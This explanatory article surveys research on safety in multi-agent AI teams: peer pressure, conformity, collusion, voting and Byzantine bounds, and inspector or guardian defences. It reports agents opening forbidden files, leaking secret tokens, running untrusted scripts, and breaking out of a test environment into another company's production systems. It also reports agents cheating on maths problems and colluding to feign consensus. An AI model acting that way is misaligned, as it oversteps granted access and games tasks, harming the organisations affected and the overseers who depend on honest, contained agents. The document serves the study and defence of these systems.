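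When Qwen3-32B had the list and history, it protected 29.8% of the secrets. When it voted on each question, it protected 97.1%, though it had no more information. Explicitly asking an agent whether an answer is risky, and letting any doubt block the answer, seems to matter a great deal, so some of pooling's benefit may come from the vote rather than the shared record.

Under a stricter measure, a pair of matched scenarios counts as a success only if the secret stays safe and the harmless question gets its full answer. Pooling succeeded in 52.9% of pairs with Qwen3-32B, 61.8% with Gemini and 57.8% with GPT-5. A company that needs both privacy and useful answers would therefore not get both in roughly two out of five cases.

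In every defence except plain reasoning, the defenders also knew in advance which combinations of facts were sensitive, an advantage that a real team may lack. A shop could mark names paired with medical purchases as sensitive, but it would struggle to foresee every pair of facts that might embarrass a customer. The data was also synthetic, and Patil and colleagues built each scenario so that only a combination of facts could reveal the secret. Real records may be messier, which could make it harder both to piece together a secret and to foresee the leak.

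Splitting a harmful aim into harmless pieces also defeats checks on stored information. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites an attack on agents' long-term memory in which colluding attackers split their aim across several innocent-looking fragments. Defences that examined one record at a time failed to detect it.

### Teammates who change their minds

The agents in the privacy experiment lacked information. Teammates may also make an agent less willing to refuse even when it knows exactly what it must not do. Laurmaa reported an experiment on this for the security company Check Point in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* (October 2026).

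The tested agent belonged to a finance team and had to write a report using a file from a folder that its instructions told it not to open. To obey, it had to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a message board with updates from ten teammates. Check Point's researchers had written all the updates, so only the tested agent ran on a model. This let them repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

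The first runs had the teammates argue openly for breaking the rule. In other runs, the teammates promised to respect the rule and later posted that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and did not ask the agent to do the same. The two series of runs had different baselines, so the table gives the baseline for each result.

| What the teammates did | Agent broke the rule | Baseline |
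|---|---|---|
| Argued that the benefit outweighed the cost | 9% | 33% |
| Insisted that the restriction had gone | 11% | 33% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% | 33% |
| One teammate reversed its position | 48% | 33% |
| Four teammates reversed | 74% | 44% |
| Eight teammates reversed | 98% | 44% |

Open persuasion made the agent more obedient to the rule, which it told one teammate was "categorical". But when eight teammates reversed, the agent kept to the rule in 2% of runs, down from 56%. A builder who tested only open persuasion would have concluded that teammates were no threat.

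The insistent teammates also claimed that several of them had already read the file, yet the agent broke the rule less often, so hearing that others had broken it was not enough by itself. Laurmaa suggests that a teammate who reverses after initially agreeing seems to have new information, while one who argues for a violation from the start is easy to recognise as a source of pressure.

The agent may even have been reasoning from evidence. In the few cases where it explained a violation, it cited an unverified message saying the restriction had been lifted. A human employee might also suspect that a rule had changed if eight colleagues who had accepted it suddenly ignored it. The safe response would have been to ask, as the agent's instructions told it to do when blocked.

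In more than 400 violations that followed at least one reversal, the agent never named a teammate as a reason, and in about 90% of them it gave no explanation at all. The teammates' influence is visible only when runs are compared, so an inspector that reads only the agent's log would miss it.

These figures come from one unnamed model in a scenario that the researchers had tuned so that the agent would break the rule about half the time. An agent less inclined to break the rule at the start might be harder to influence. The teammates' scripts were also unusually uniform, although in a follow-up, messages from agents that had really broken the rule had as much influence as the scripted ones. Check Point also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells software that blocks forbidden actions from outside the model, and Laurmaa's article ends by promoting it.

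Open pressure sometimes works. According to Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, AE Studio gave coding agents a secret access token, told them not to share it and sent them to a forum for help with a bug. The forum's 24 other agents demanded the token and asked the agent to run an untrusted script before they would help. Over 181 trials with nine recent models, agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24%. On an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%.

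The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Under open pressure, Check Point's agent broke its rule in 9% to 17% of runs, and AE Studio's agents leaked the token in 15%. The baselines differed because Check Point's agent needed the forbidden file to finish its report even when nobody urged it to break the rule, while AE Studio's comparison group had little reason to leak the token. The models differed too. Most of the leaked tokens came from DeepSeek and GLM-5.3, so an average over nine models is a poor estimate for any one of them.

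Persistent pressure may also overcome an agent's refusals. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos*, which Bau Lab (2026) summarises, an agent refused at least 12 times before giving in to sustained emotional pressure that drew on a real privacy violation it had committed earlier. Refusal can also depend on who is asking. In one set of tests discussed later, robots accepted requests from a peer that they refused from an outsider.

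### When a group decides differently from its members

Check Point's experiment put one real agent among scripted ones. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) let all the agents in a group influence each other. Twelve agents, all running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, acted as security monitors. They could escalate an alert, which kept it open for a human to review, or dismiss it as harmless.

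The agents met in random pairs. Each chose before seeing its partner's choice, and then both stored the result in a memory of their last five meetings. Under their instructions, agents earned a reward for making the same choice as their partner. Every agent was honest for the first 15 rounds. Magistrali and Shani then replaced some with adversaries that always chose to dismiss.

The groups departed from individual judgement even without an adversary. Two alerts about backups differed only in whether one unimportant record was missing. An agent deciding alone was almost equally likely to dismiss either alert, with a gap of 4 percentage points. When agents could see each other's choices but not their reasons, the gap grew to 28 points, and groups more often dismissed the alert that a lone agent was less likely to dismiss. Clear-cut alerts showed no such effect. Testing each agent alone would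 therefore miss the problem in borderline cases, where judgement matters most.

The group's response to an attack was still predictable. Let N be the number of agents, k the number of adversaries and m the probability that an honest agent dismisses the alert. The chance that an agent's next partner dismisses is then roughly

φ = ((N − k) × m + k) / N.

If honest agents dismiss 60% of the time (m = 0.6) and four of the 12 agents are adversaries, φ is (8 × 0.6 + 4) / 12, or about 73%. From runs without adversaries, Magistrali and Shani had measured how likely an agent was to dismiss depending on how many of its five remembered partners had done so. They averaged these probabilities, weighting each by how often that number of dismissals would occur at the new φ. The average is a new value of m, which changes φ again. They repeated the calculation until m stopped changing, and used that value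 as the forecast.

The forecasts were recorded before the attacks were run. With two adversaries, the forecast was that honest agents would dismiss 59.9% of the time, and the measured rate was 60.6%. With four, the forecast was 65.4% and the measured rate was 65.8%. With five, the forecast was 68.0% and the measured rate was 68.5%. In this setting, a builder could estimate how far a group would shift by watching its ordinary work, without staging the attack.

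The shift was also largely reversible. After Magistrali and Shani replaced six adversaries with honest agents, average behaviour in the main scenario returned close to its earlier level, whether the attack had lasted five rounds or 30. If the group had dismissed a real threat in the meantime, the resulting damage would remain.

The experiment is better evidence about borderline judgements than about refusal of clear harm, because dismissing the alert in the main scenario was not objectively wrong. The agents also conformed partly because their instructions rewarded agreement. Real teams may have weaker incentives to agree, although a coder and a reviewer who both want to finish a project still have some.

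A group may also do worse than its members without any adversary. According to the newsletter The Slow AI, Anthropic found that teams of agents wrote code that recommended more misinformation than a single agent's code did. In another task, a team designing a sepsis treatment policy put more weight on cost than a single agent did. The newsletter attributes this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member assumes somebody else will object. Division of labour could produce the same result, because an agent working on one part of a policy may never see what the whole policy does.

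### Warnings that did not stop the danger

An agent that recognises a danger can warn its teammates, which should make the team safer than its weakest member. In chemistry-laboratory tests by Peigné and colleagues, such a warning stopped an attack after the first agent had fallen for it. Results from longer simulations have been less encouraging.

Emergence AI, a company that builds agents for businesses, has run two sets of simulated worlds in which agents work, vote and remember past events. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five worlds that ran for 15 days, four using a single model each and one mixing several. The world that used only Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no recorded violence. But agents based on the same model committed theft and intimidation in the mixed world, according to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study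 finds*. This fits the idea that peers change how an agent behaves, but with only one mixed world, the difference could also be due to chance.

The second set, published in September 2026, had eight worlds with ten agents each. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers first sent the agents messages with a malicious link. Later messages appeared to come from another resident, and the last wave carried hostile instructions in the text itself. One world had already died out. In the other seven, agents recognised the threat and warned the rest, but some agents kept interacting with the malicious content. A few saved it in their long-term memory as useful technical information, and one tried to open the link again about 46 hours after the attack ended. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* points out that a check immediately after the attack could have given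 the impression that the danger was over.

A second attack used a forged memo from the world's administrator, claiming that a planned law would shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. The agents in every world began to act on this claim before verifying it. Several agents in the DeepSeek world checked it and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating.

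These results support a narrower claim than Check Point's, which is that recognising a threat and warning others did not reliably stop agents from engaging with it. The worlds had no comparison group of agents that faced the same messages alone, so it is unclear whether the presence of peers made agents more likely to engage. Emergence also has a commercial interest, and it argues that agents need safeguards outside the model.

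Objections can fail because the agents that object have no power to stop the others. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on mathematical problems. Some learned to cheat, and cheating then spread suddenly through the group. Other agents tried to counter it but lacked the tools to stop it, so their refusal to cheat kept only their own work honest. By contrast, in the pooling defence of Patil and colleagues, a single objection was enough to block an answer because every agent had a veto.

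An agent also cited its peers' example in the most serious real case so far. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of them had been exchanging notes through a shared software cache. In one message, which OpenAI later published and Laurmaa quotes, an agent acknowledged that the intrusion was outside its intended scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

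The message shows that an agent recognised a limit and cited its peers' conduct as one reason for crossing it. It does not show how much that reason mattered, because the agent also cited the impossible task, and nobody can rerun the incident without the peers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that the agents were already behaving somewhat misaligned, so the example of others may have helped them justify what they were doing anyway. The foundation knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group.

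### Sharing requests and hiding conduct

Both problems have a possible remedy. If harmless answers combine into a leak, the agents can share what outsiders have asked them. If bad examples spread, the builder can stop agents from seeing what their peers do. Each remedy has some support, but the first gives agents more information about their teammates and the second gives them less.

Pooling requests worked well in the tests by Patil and colleagues, but the shared record brings together the pieces that the team is trying to keep apart. An attacker who takes over one defender may therefore no longer need to question the others. Letting a single vote block an answer prevents a deceived majority from overruling an honest minority, but a malicious defender could use its veto to block every request. The experiments had no malicious defenders, so they did not measure either risk.

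Check Point's results suggest how much hiding peer behaviour could help. The agent broke the rule in 98% of runs when it saw eight reversals and in 44% when it saw none. But 44% is still a poor result, and it occurred because the agent had its own reason to open the folder. Hiding messages would also remove warnings and corrections, and it would prevent pooling unless the team shared requests but hid each member's response. Neither experiment tested that combination.

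Showing agents their peers' reasons may sometimes work better than hiding them. Magistrali and Shani compared groups that saw only their peers' choices with groups that also saw a one-sentence reason from each honest agent. In one scenario with a moderate number of adversaries, the attack raised honest agents' dismissal rate by 21 percentage points when reasons were hidden, but the rate fell by 2 points when reasons were visible. Visible reasons did better in all eight matched pairs of runs. An agent that sees why a colleague escalated an alert can weigh that reason against an adversary's confident dismissal.

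Visible reasons protected groups less under heavier and longer attack. Magistrali and Shani counted a group as captured when at least 75% of its honest agents chose to dismiss for three rounds in a row. When six of the 12 agents were adversaries, no group that saw reasons was captured within 20 rounds, but some were captured in runs of 60 rounds. Visible reasons may therefore give a human supervisor more time to notice the attack, but the supervisor is still needed.

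## Agreement among agents as a check

A team can also have several agents answer the same question and keep the answer that most of them give. In the shop example, five agents might each look up the tax rate. If four report 17% and one reports 7%, the team uses 17% without having to work out why the fifth agent was wrong.

In a vote, the agents answer separately and a program or an orchestrator counts the answers. In a debate, they also read each other's answers and arguments, usually over several rounds, and may change their answers before the count. Both are consistency checks because the team compares outputs and discards those that don't match. Debate lets agents correct each other's mistakes, but it also lets a malicious agent influence the others' votes.

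Agreement is only indirect evidence that an answer is correct. Five agents that consult the same outdated tax table will agree on the wrong rate. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) found that unanimous panels of three language models were wrong 18% of the time.

### What one bad vote costs

Suppose a question has two possible answers, each of five agents is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three agents are right, which has a probability of

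10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

If one member always votes for the wrong answer, at least three of the four honest agents have to be right. The probability of a correct majority falls to 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴, or about 0.82. The table adds two worse cases.

| Team of five | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Five honest agents, each right 80% of the time | 94% |
| One agent always wrong, four honest agents at 80% | 82% |
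| Two agents always wrong, three honest agents at 80% | 51% |
| One agent always wrong, which also talks the four honest agents down to 60% | 48% |

One saboteur that only votes removes most of the benefit of voting, since a single honest agent would have been right 80% of the time without a vote. A saboteur that also persuades its teammates does slightly more damage than two saboteurs that only vote.

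The 94% depends on three assumptions: most voters are honest, their errors are independent, and honest agents keep their view when a malicious teammate argues against it. If three of the five agents are malicious, they win every vote.

Agents' independence is doubtful when they all run on the same model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a software project in which 18 of 30 agents running on the same model separately gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, more than half of the agents in a group chose one of two kinds of project, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

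Suppose instead that all five agents in the example share a misconception that makes them wrong together on 10% of questions. Each agent is still right 80% of the time overall, and their errors on the remaining questions are independent. The majority is then right 89% of the time instead of 94%. Adding more agents can't raise this above 90%, because every new agent shares the misconception.

Using different models should help, as in the design discussed later that adds a second planner built on a different model, but it does not guarantee independent errors. Stan and Napoletano's panels combined models from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose estimated reliabilities on two-option questions were about 74%, 68% and 68%. If their errors were independent, a unanimous panel would be wrong about 7% of the time, but Stan and Napoletano found 18%. The comparison is rough because the models discussed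 the questions and may have influenced each other, but it suggests that their errors overlapped.

### The Byzantine bound

Distributed computing offers a classical result on how many traitors a group can tolerate. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved it in 1980, and Lamport and his colleagues later described the problem in terms of Byzantine generals, which is where the "Byzantine agents" of *TAMAS* get their name. Suppose f of n agents may behave in any way at all, including telling different teammates different things. The honest agents can be sure of settling on the same value only if

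n ≥ 3f + 1.

A team therefore needs four agents to tolerate one traitor and seven to tolerate two. A team of five can tolerate only one.

Three agents are too few because an honest one can't work out who is lying. Suppose the reviewer hears "approve" from the planner, but the coder reports that the planner said "reject". Either the planner told them different things or the coder is misreporting, and the reviewer receives the same messages in both cases. A fourth agent adds another report for comparison.

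The bound assumes that messages arrive within a known time and that recipients know who sent each message but can't prove to anyone else what the sender said. Digital signatures provide that proof, so the honest agents can agree however many traitors there are, as long as messages still arrive on time. If messages can be delayed for an unknown time, the bound applies even with signatures.

Many agent teams don't meet these conditions because an agent can't reliably tell who sent a message. Others don't need the bound. If a trusted program collects one vote from each agent and announces the result, no agent can report different votes to different teammates.

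When a team meets the bound, its honest agents are guaranteed to finish with the same value, but that value may be wrong. If they all started with the same value, they keep it. For example, if every honest agent starts with a tax rate of 7%, they all finish with 7%, whether or not that rate is correct. Because the procedure takes the honest agents' starting values as given, it offers no protection if a malicious agent has already talked them into a wrong answer.

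### Can one member talk the others round?

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested such persuasion in debates among three agents. One agent received a wrong answer and tried to persuade the other two to accept it. The agents gave their initial answers in the first round, and the majority answer after the third round became the group's. The questions came from four sets covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law.

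The table gives the range of results over the four sets, in percentage points. The first column of figures shows how the accuracy of the majority vote changed between the initial and final answers. The second shows the change in how often the other agents agreed with the adversary.

| Model | Change in accuracy | Change in agreement with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −30 to −20 | +28 to +40 |
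| Llama 3 8B | −25 to −12 | +33 to +43 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −23 to −9 | +18 to +30 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −17 to −9 | +10 to +23 |
| GPT-4o | −6 to +9 | −10 to −5 |

Four of the five models lost accuracy on every set as the debate went on. The adversary already cast a wrong vote at the start, so these losses come on top of the damage from that vote. GPT-4o, the strongest model, moved away from the adversary on every set and gained accuracy on two of them. But on the questions about misconceptions, more convincing arguments turned its gain of 2.6 points into a loss of 5.

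Longer debates of up to nine rounds did not help, and agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger groups of up to six agents were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still fell by a similar amount from round to round. Warning agents that a teammate might try to mislead them helped some models and not others, like the safety instructions in BAD-ACTS. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o's results suggest that stronger models may be harder to mislead.

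In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht. The researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. After four rounds of discussion and a vote, the team's ranking was only slightly worse than without the saboteur. This held for different team sizes and combinations of models.

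Pappu and colleagues suggest that the agents' tendency to compromise diluted the saboteur's influence. This would also explain much of the difference from the 2024 debates. A ranking allows a middle position, so one extreme view can move an item by a place or two without ruining the list, whereas a bank transfer must be either approved or blocked. The saboteur's ranking was also as wrong as possible, which probably made it easier to discount than a plausible error. Newer models cannot explain the better result, because the models in this test, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, were again from 2024.

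### The same habit dilutes experts

Compromise hurts accuracy when one member knows more than the others. In another version of the moon task, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the expert reasoning behind the correct ranking. The team's error was 79% larger than the expert's. When they told the team who the expert was, the team's error was 82% larger than the expert's, and the difference between the two results was well within the margin of error. Teams of eight did worse relative to the expert than teams of two or four.

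The conversations show how this happened. In one, the expert explained that a portable heater should not move up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon and their suits regulated temperature. A teammate called these points valid but still proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more tended to fall further short of their expert, with a correlation of 0.55 in the moon task.

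Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five sets of exam-style questions. They report that the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an ideal that always picks a correct answer if any member has one. No single model could match that ideal, and the results look quite different when the teams are compared with the best single model.

| Question set | Vote without discussion | Discussion, then vote | Discussion, expert named | Best single model |
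|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83% | 86% | 86% | 86.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 83% | 78% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 60% | 52% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 36% | 29% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 75% | 73.5% |

Teams that discussed the questions without being told which member was strongest came within two points of the best single model on four of the five sets. They also beat a vote without discussion on every set, and doubled its accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam. Each set had only 100 questions, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance. Teams that were told which member was strongest on each question beat the best single model on four sets, but a working team would rarely have that information.

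Debate among honest agents can therefore add accuracy, which a builder has to weigh against the opening it gives to a persuasive attacker.

### Colluders who feign a consensus

An agent that sees two teammates support the same view may assume they reached it independently. Colluding agents can exploit this by endorsing each other. Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, tested this and two related strategies in teams of five with two attackers. Each team had up to three rounds to solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge or programming.

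In a false consensus, the colluders praise each other's answers and question anyone who disagrees. In targeted suppression, they concentrate on discrediting one honest agent. In group exclusion, they reject any proposal from outside their group. The table shows the share of problems on which the attackers misled the team into a wrong answer, averaged over five datasets. The first two rows cover uncoordinated attacks by agents that spread false information or have a malicious personality.

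| Attack | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information, uncoordinated | 32% | 32% | 47% |
| Malicious personality, uncoordinated | 28% | 33% | 27% |
| False consensus | 46% | 52% | 54% |
| Targeted suppression | 43% | 51% | 48% |
| Group exclusion | 44% | 44% | 54% |

A false consensus succeeded more often than the stronger uncoordinated attack on each model, by 15, 19 and 6 percentage points. Some individual datasets were exceptions. On one set of school mathematics problems, uncoordinated false information succeeded against Qwen3-235B in 53% of cases, and a false consensus succeeded in 46%.

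Part of the advantage attackers gain by coordinating may come from vote-counting. Two attackers who support the same wrong answer need to persuade only one honest agent to get a majority of five, while two who support different wrong answers split their votes. In one of the paper's examples, the team is deciding whether to remove a necessary safety check from a program. An honest agent refutes the two attackers with facts when they argue separately, but they persuade an honest teammate when they back each other up.

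### Finding and removing the colluders

Tao and colleagues also built a defence, called GroupGuard, that looks for suspicious relationships between agents. It works in three steps.

**Monitoring.** An auditor agent reads every message and labels it as support, questioning or neutral information. From these labels it builds a map of who supports and who questions whom, then looks for clusters of agents that often endorse each other. To detect a false consensus, it gives each cluster a suspicion score:

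suspicion = α × loyalty + (1 − α) × aggression.

Loyalty measures how strongly the members support each other, aggression measures how strongly they question outsiders who disagree, and α sets the weight of each. In an invented example where α is 0.6, a cluster with a loyalty of 0.9 and an aggression of 0.5 scores 0.74. For group exclusion, the auditor replaces aggression with the share of outsiders that the cluster has attacked. Two colluders who attack all three teammates would score the maximum on this part.

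To detect targeted suppression, the auditor looks for a possible victim, meaning an agent that receives far more questioning than average, mostly from a few sources, and whose trust score is falling quickly. The trust score is the share of messages directed at an agent that support it. If all three signs are present, the auditor marks the main attackers as suspects.

**Bait tasks.** Honest agents who are right may also agree with each other and question a mistaken colleague, so a high score is not proof. GroupGuard therefore gives the suspects multiple-choice tasks whose options run from harmless to malicious, with a higher score for a more malicious choice. A good task separates the two kinds of agent:

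quality = average score of malicious agents − average score of honest agents.

A task's quality is the malicious agents' average on it minus the honest agents' average. If malicious agents average 3.4 and honest ones 1.2, the quality is 2.2. The builder estimates these averages in simulations with agents known to be malicious or honest. A search procedure then looks for the tasks with the highest quality, and 10% of the time a language model writes new candidates based on the best ones so far.

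When a suspect agent fails the test, the system permanently cuts all its outgoing connections, so the agent can no longer send messages to its teammates. The honest agents stay connected. Some inspectors are more targeted and correct single sentences instead.

In the earlier voting example, two attackers among five agents reduce the majority's accuracy to 51%. Removing both leaves three honest agents, whose majority is right about 90% of the time. If the system removes one attacker but mistakes an honest agent for the other, the majority of the remaining three is right 64% of the time.

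Tao and colleagues report that GroupGuard detected attackers with an accuracy of up to 88% and that removing them effectively restored the team's performance. Accuracy is a generous measure, because with two attackers among five agents, a detector that flagged nobody would still classify 60% of the agents correctly. In a real system where colluders are rare, most of the agents flagged could still be innocent, for the reasons given earlier about false alarms. An attacker that recognised the bait as a test could also evade detection by choosing the harmless option.

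### Weighing votes by past reliability

A team can also keep every member but give some votes more weight. Stan and Napoletano first test each model on questions with known answers to estimate how reliable it is. About 25 questions were enough. On a new question, the models propose answers, challenge each other's answers or concede. A formula then counts only who supported which answer, not the arguments or the confidence each model claims.

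For a two-option question, the weight of an agent that is right with probability p is

w = log(p / (1 − p)).

An agent that is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its vote for one answer counts as evidence for the other. Suppose an agent that is right 60% of the time votes for A, while two agents that are each right only 20% of the time vote for B. An unweighted majority vote chooses B. But the first agent's vote favours A by 1.5 to 1, and each vote for B is evidence for A at odds of 4 to 1. If the agents' errors are independent, the combined odds are 1.5 × 4 × 4, or 24 to 1 in favour of A.

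The method can therefore overcome a malicious majority if the malicious members' past conduct has shown them to be unreliable. In the paper's attack tests, corrupted members had estimated reliabilities of 18% to 24%, compared with 55% to 66% for genuine ones. However, colluders do not make independent errors. If the two unreliable agents always vote together, the second adds no information and the odds in the example are only 6 to 1. For questions with several options, Stan and Napoletano use a more detailed version that also estimates which wrong answers each agent tends to give.

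Without an attack, weighting improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points over a plain vote. It did more to bring stated confidence in line with actual accuracy, leaving an average gap of 0.016, while every earlier method tested that gave graded confidence had a gap above 0.15. A simpler method with the same correction for overconfidence matched this gap and was more accurate. Under attack, weighting was the most accurate method on two-option questions and on some questions with more options, though a trained combination of votes did better on others.

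The weights are only as reliable as the records they are based on. An agent that behaves well during calibration and then turns hostile keeps its good reputation until somebody tests it again. Attackers can also defeat the method by taking turns misbehaving, so that no single agent builds up a bad record.

In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) propose SecMAS, a method that needs no past record. Several agents with the same role answer each part of a job. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how similar the answers are. The team uses the answer that is most similar to a sufficiently large group of the others. Wang and colleagues report that SecMAS defended against every attack they tried, including attacks designed against it, and worked about as well as existing methods when there was no attack.

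SecMAS relies on an honest majority in each group of agents. Wang and colleagues prove limits on how far an attacker can pull the chosen answer away from the correct one, but these limits are based on similarity in meaning. The program may score two tax reports as very similar when they differ only in the tax rate, even though one would make the shop's accounts wrong.

Neither method uses a language model to judge the agents' arguments, so a malicious agent has no judge to persuade, but neither does an honest agent with a good argument.

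### Scepticism and the lone dissenter

An agent that disagrees with all the others may be lying, or it may be the only one that has the decisive fact. Anthropic tested both situations with its Claude models. In the first test, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent received no warning of this, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest reports.

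Newer models were better at working out which agents to distrust. When the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

The second test rewarded openness to dissent. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for instance in a hiring decision. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members showed that the other was better. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

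Anthropic concludes that making agents generally more sceptical or more trusting would solve one problem but worsen the other. An agent that learns to dismiss anyone who contradicts the group will ignore both a liar and a colleague who has a fact the others lack. Mythos 5 did best in both tests, so better judgement can reduce the trade-off. However, the tests were separate, so they do not show how well it would do against a liar who claims to have a decisive private fact.

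Anthropic compares this with human institutions such as courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but still protect a lone witness. Reputation helps people decide whom to trust, and reliability weights give agents a simple version of it. Information about who knows what may also help. Pappu and colleagues tested a task in which each agent held private facts about one election candidate. Telling the team which agent knew about which candidate reduced its extra error from 66% to 17%, though both figures are imprecise. The builder would have to supply this information, because a malicious agent could claim to be the expert.

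A builder can also treat a dissenting answer as a reason to look at the evidence before counting votes. If four agents report a tax rate of 17% and the fifth says the law changed last month, a teammate can check the current law.

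## Agents that inspect their teammates' messages

An inspector can catch an error before the next agent reads it, whereas a vote catches it only after the discussion has ended, when teammates may already have built on it. But the inspector has to notice the error, which a malicious agent will try to prevent.

### One message under five designs

Suppose the shop's researcher sends the coder three sentences: sales tax applies to every item, the rate is 7%, and the tax return is due on the tenth of the month. The correct rate is 17%, but the other two sentences are true. Five designs would handle this message differently.

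| Design | Who inspects | What follows an alarm | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | The coder, whose role description tells it to question what it receives | The coder asks the researcher to justify or correct the rate | An extra exchange |
| Rewriting inspector | A separate agent that intercepts every message | The coder receives a corrected message | A true statement may become false |
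| Guardian | A separate agent that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" | The run stops and the user gets no report | The whole job |
| Trust score | A quick screen, then a jury of teammates | The jury blocks the message and the researcher loses trust. If its trust falls too low, a fresh copy replaces it | A blocked message and some lost trust |
| Sentence corrector | A separate agent that checks each sentence | The coder receives the message with only the rate corrected, and the researcher loses its vote | A wrong correction and a lost vote |

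A guardian looks for hostile behaviour, so it may let the false 7% figure through, whereas the correcting designs only have to detect that the figure is wrong. A challenger also has to detect the error, but it then questions the researcher, who can lie again.

### Challengers and rewriting inspectors

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested agents that challenge their teammates' messages and inspectors that rewrite them. The work dates from 2024 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

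One of Huang and colleagues' teams consisted of an analyst, a coder and a tester that worked in a fixed sequence on 164 short programming problems. The researchers made the coder unreliable either by telling it to make errors that its teammates would overlook or by using software to insert errors into its messages. The table gives the percentage of problems that the team solved.

| Coder | No defence | Challengers | Inspector | Both |
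|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Told to make hidden errors | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted by software | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The share of lost performance that a defence recovers is

(score with attack and defence − score with attack only) / (score without attack − score with attack only).

Together, the two defences recovered 96.4% of the performance lost to the coder told to hide its errors, calculated as (75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3). This is the best case for this one team, and the abstract wrongly describes it as a share of errors. Against errors inserted by software, the same combination recovered 93%. Neither defence was consistently better than the other.

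The defences did little harm when the coder was reliable. The largest loss, with challengers alone, was two or three problems out of 164, which may be due to chance.

The effect of a faulty agent also depended on how the team was organised. Averaged over programming, arithmetic, translation and text grading, performance fell by 23.7% in fixed sequences, 10.5% in teams whose members all talked to each other and 5.5% in hierarchies. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of an answer and can discard a bad one. However, in the paper's conclusion they report falls of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchies under the two kinds of fault, which would make hierarchies no better than teams whose members all talked to each other. The study also tested only two systems with each structure.

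A hierarchy offers less protection if the faulty agent is the one that assigns the work. Huang and colleagues compared a faulty task-giver with a faulty worker in two systems. The faulty task-giver lowered the programming score further in both, to 25.3 instead of 29.3 in one and to 22.0 instead of 26.8 in the other. An inspector that reads only the workers' messages would miss the task-giver's errors, which are more damaging.

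### Guardians that stop the run

Nöther and colleagues tested guardians on a later version of BAD-ACTS, which has 238 harmful actions and a fifth team that acts as a personal assistant. The guardian reads every message between agents. It is instructed to answer "unsafe" only if it is absolutely sure, and that answer ends the run.

Each agent plays the malicious role in turn, and this version counts an attack as successful if at least one of them brings about the harmful action. Its success rates are therefore higher than the averages given earlier for BAD-ACTS. The last column of the table is calculated from the published success rate and relative change.

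| Model | Attack success without guardian | Relative change | Attack success with guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | −55% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | −27% | 55% |
| Mistral Nemo | 59% | −63% | 22% |
| Command-R | 49% | −30% | 34% |

The guardian helped every model, whereas the short safety instructions in the same benchmark helped only some. However, more than half of the attacks on GPT-4.1 teams still succeeded. In the newspaper team, the guardian cut attack success by 85% with Llama and 88% with Mistral Nemo, but by only 18% with GPT-4.1. The malicious agent always ran on the same model as its teammates, and GPT-4.1 may have been better at making a harmful request look like part of the job.

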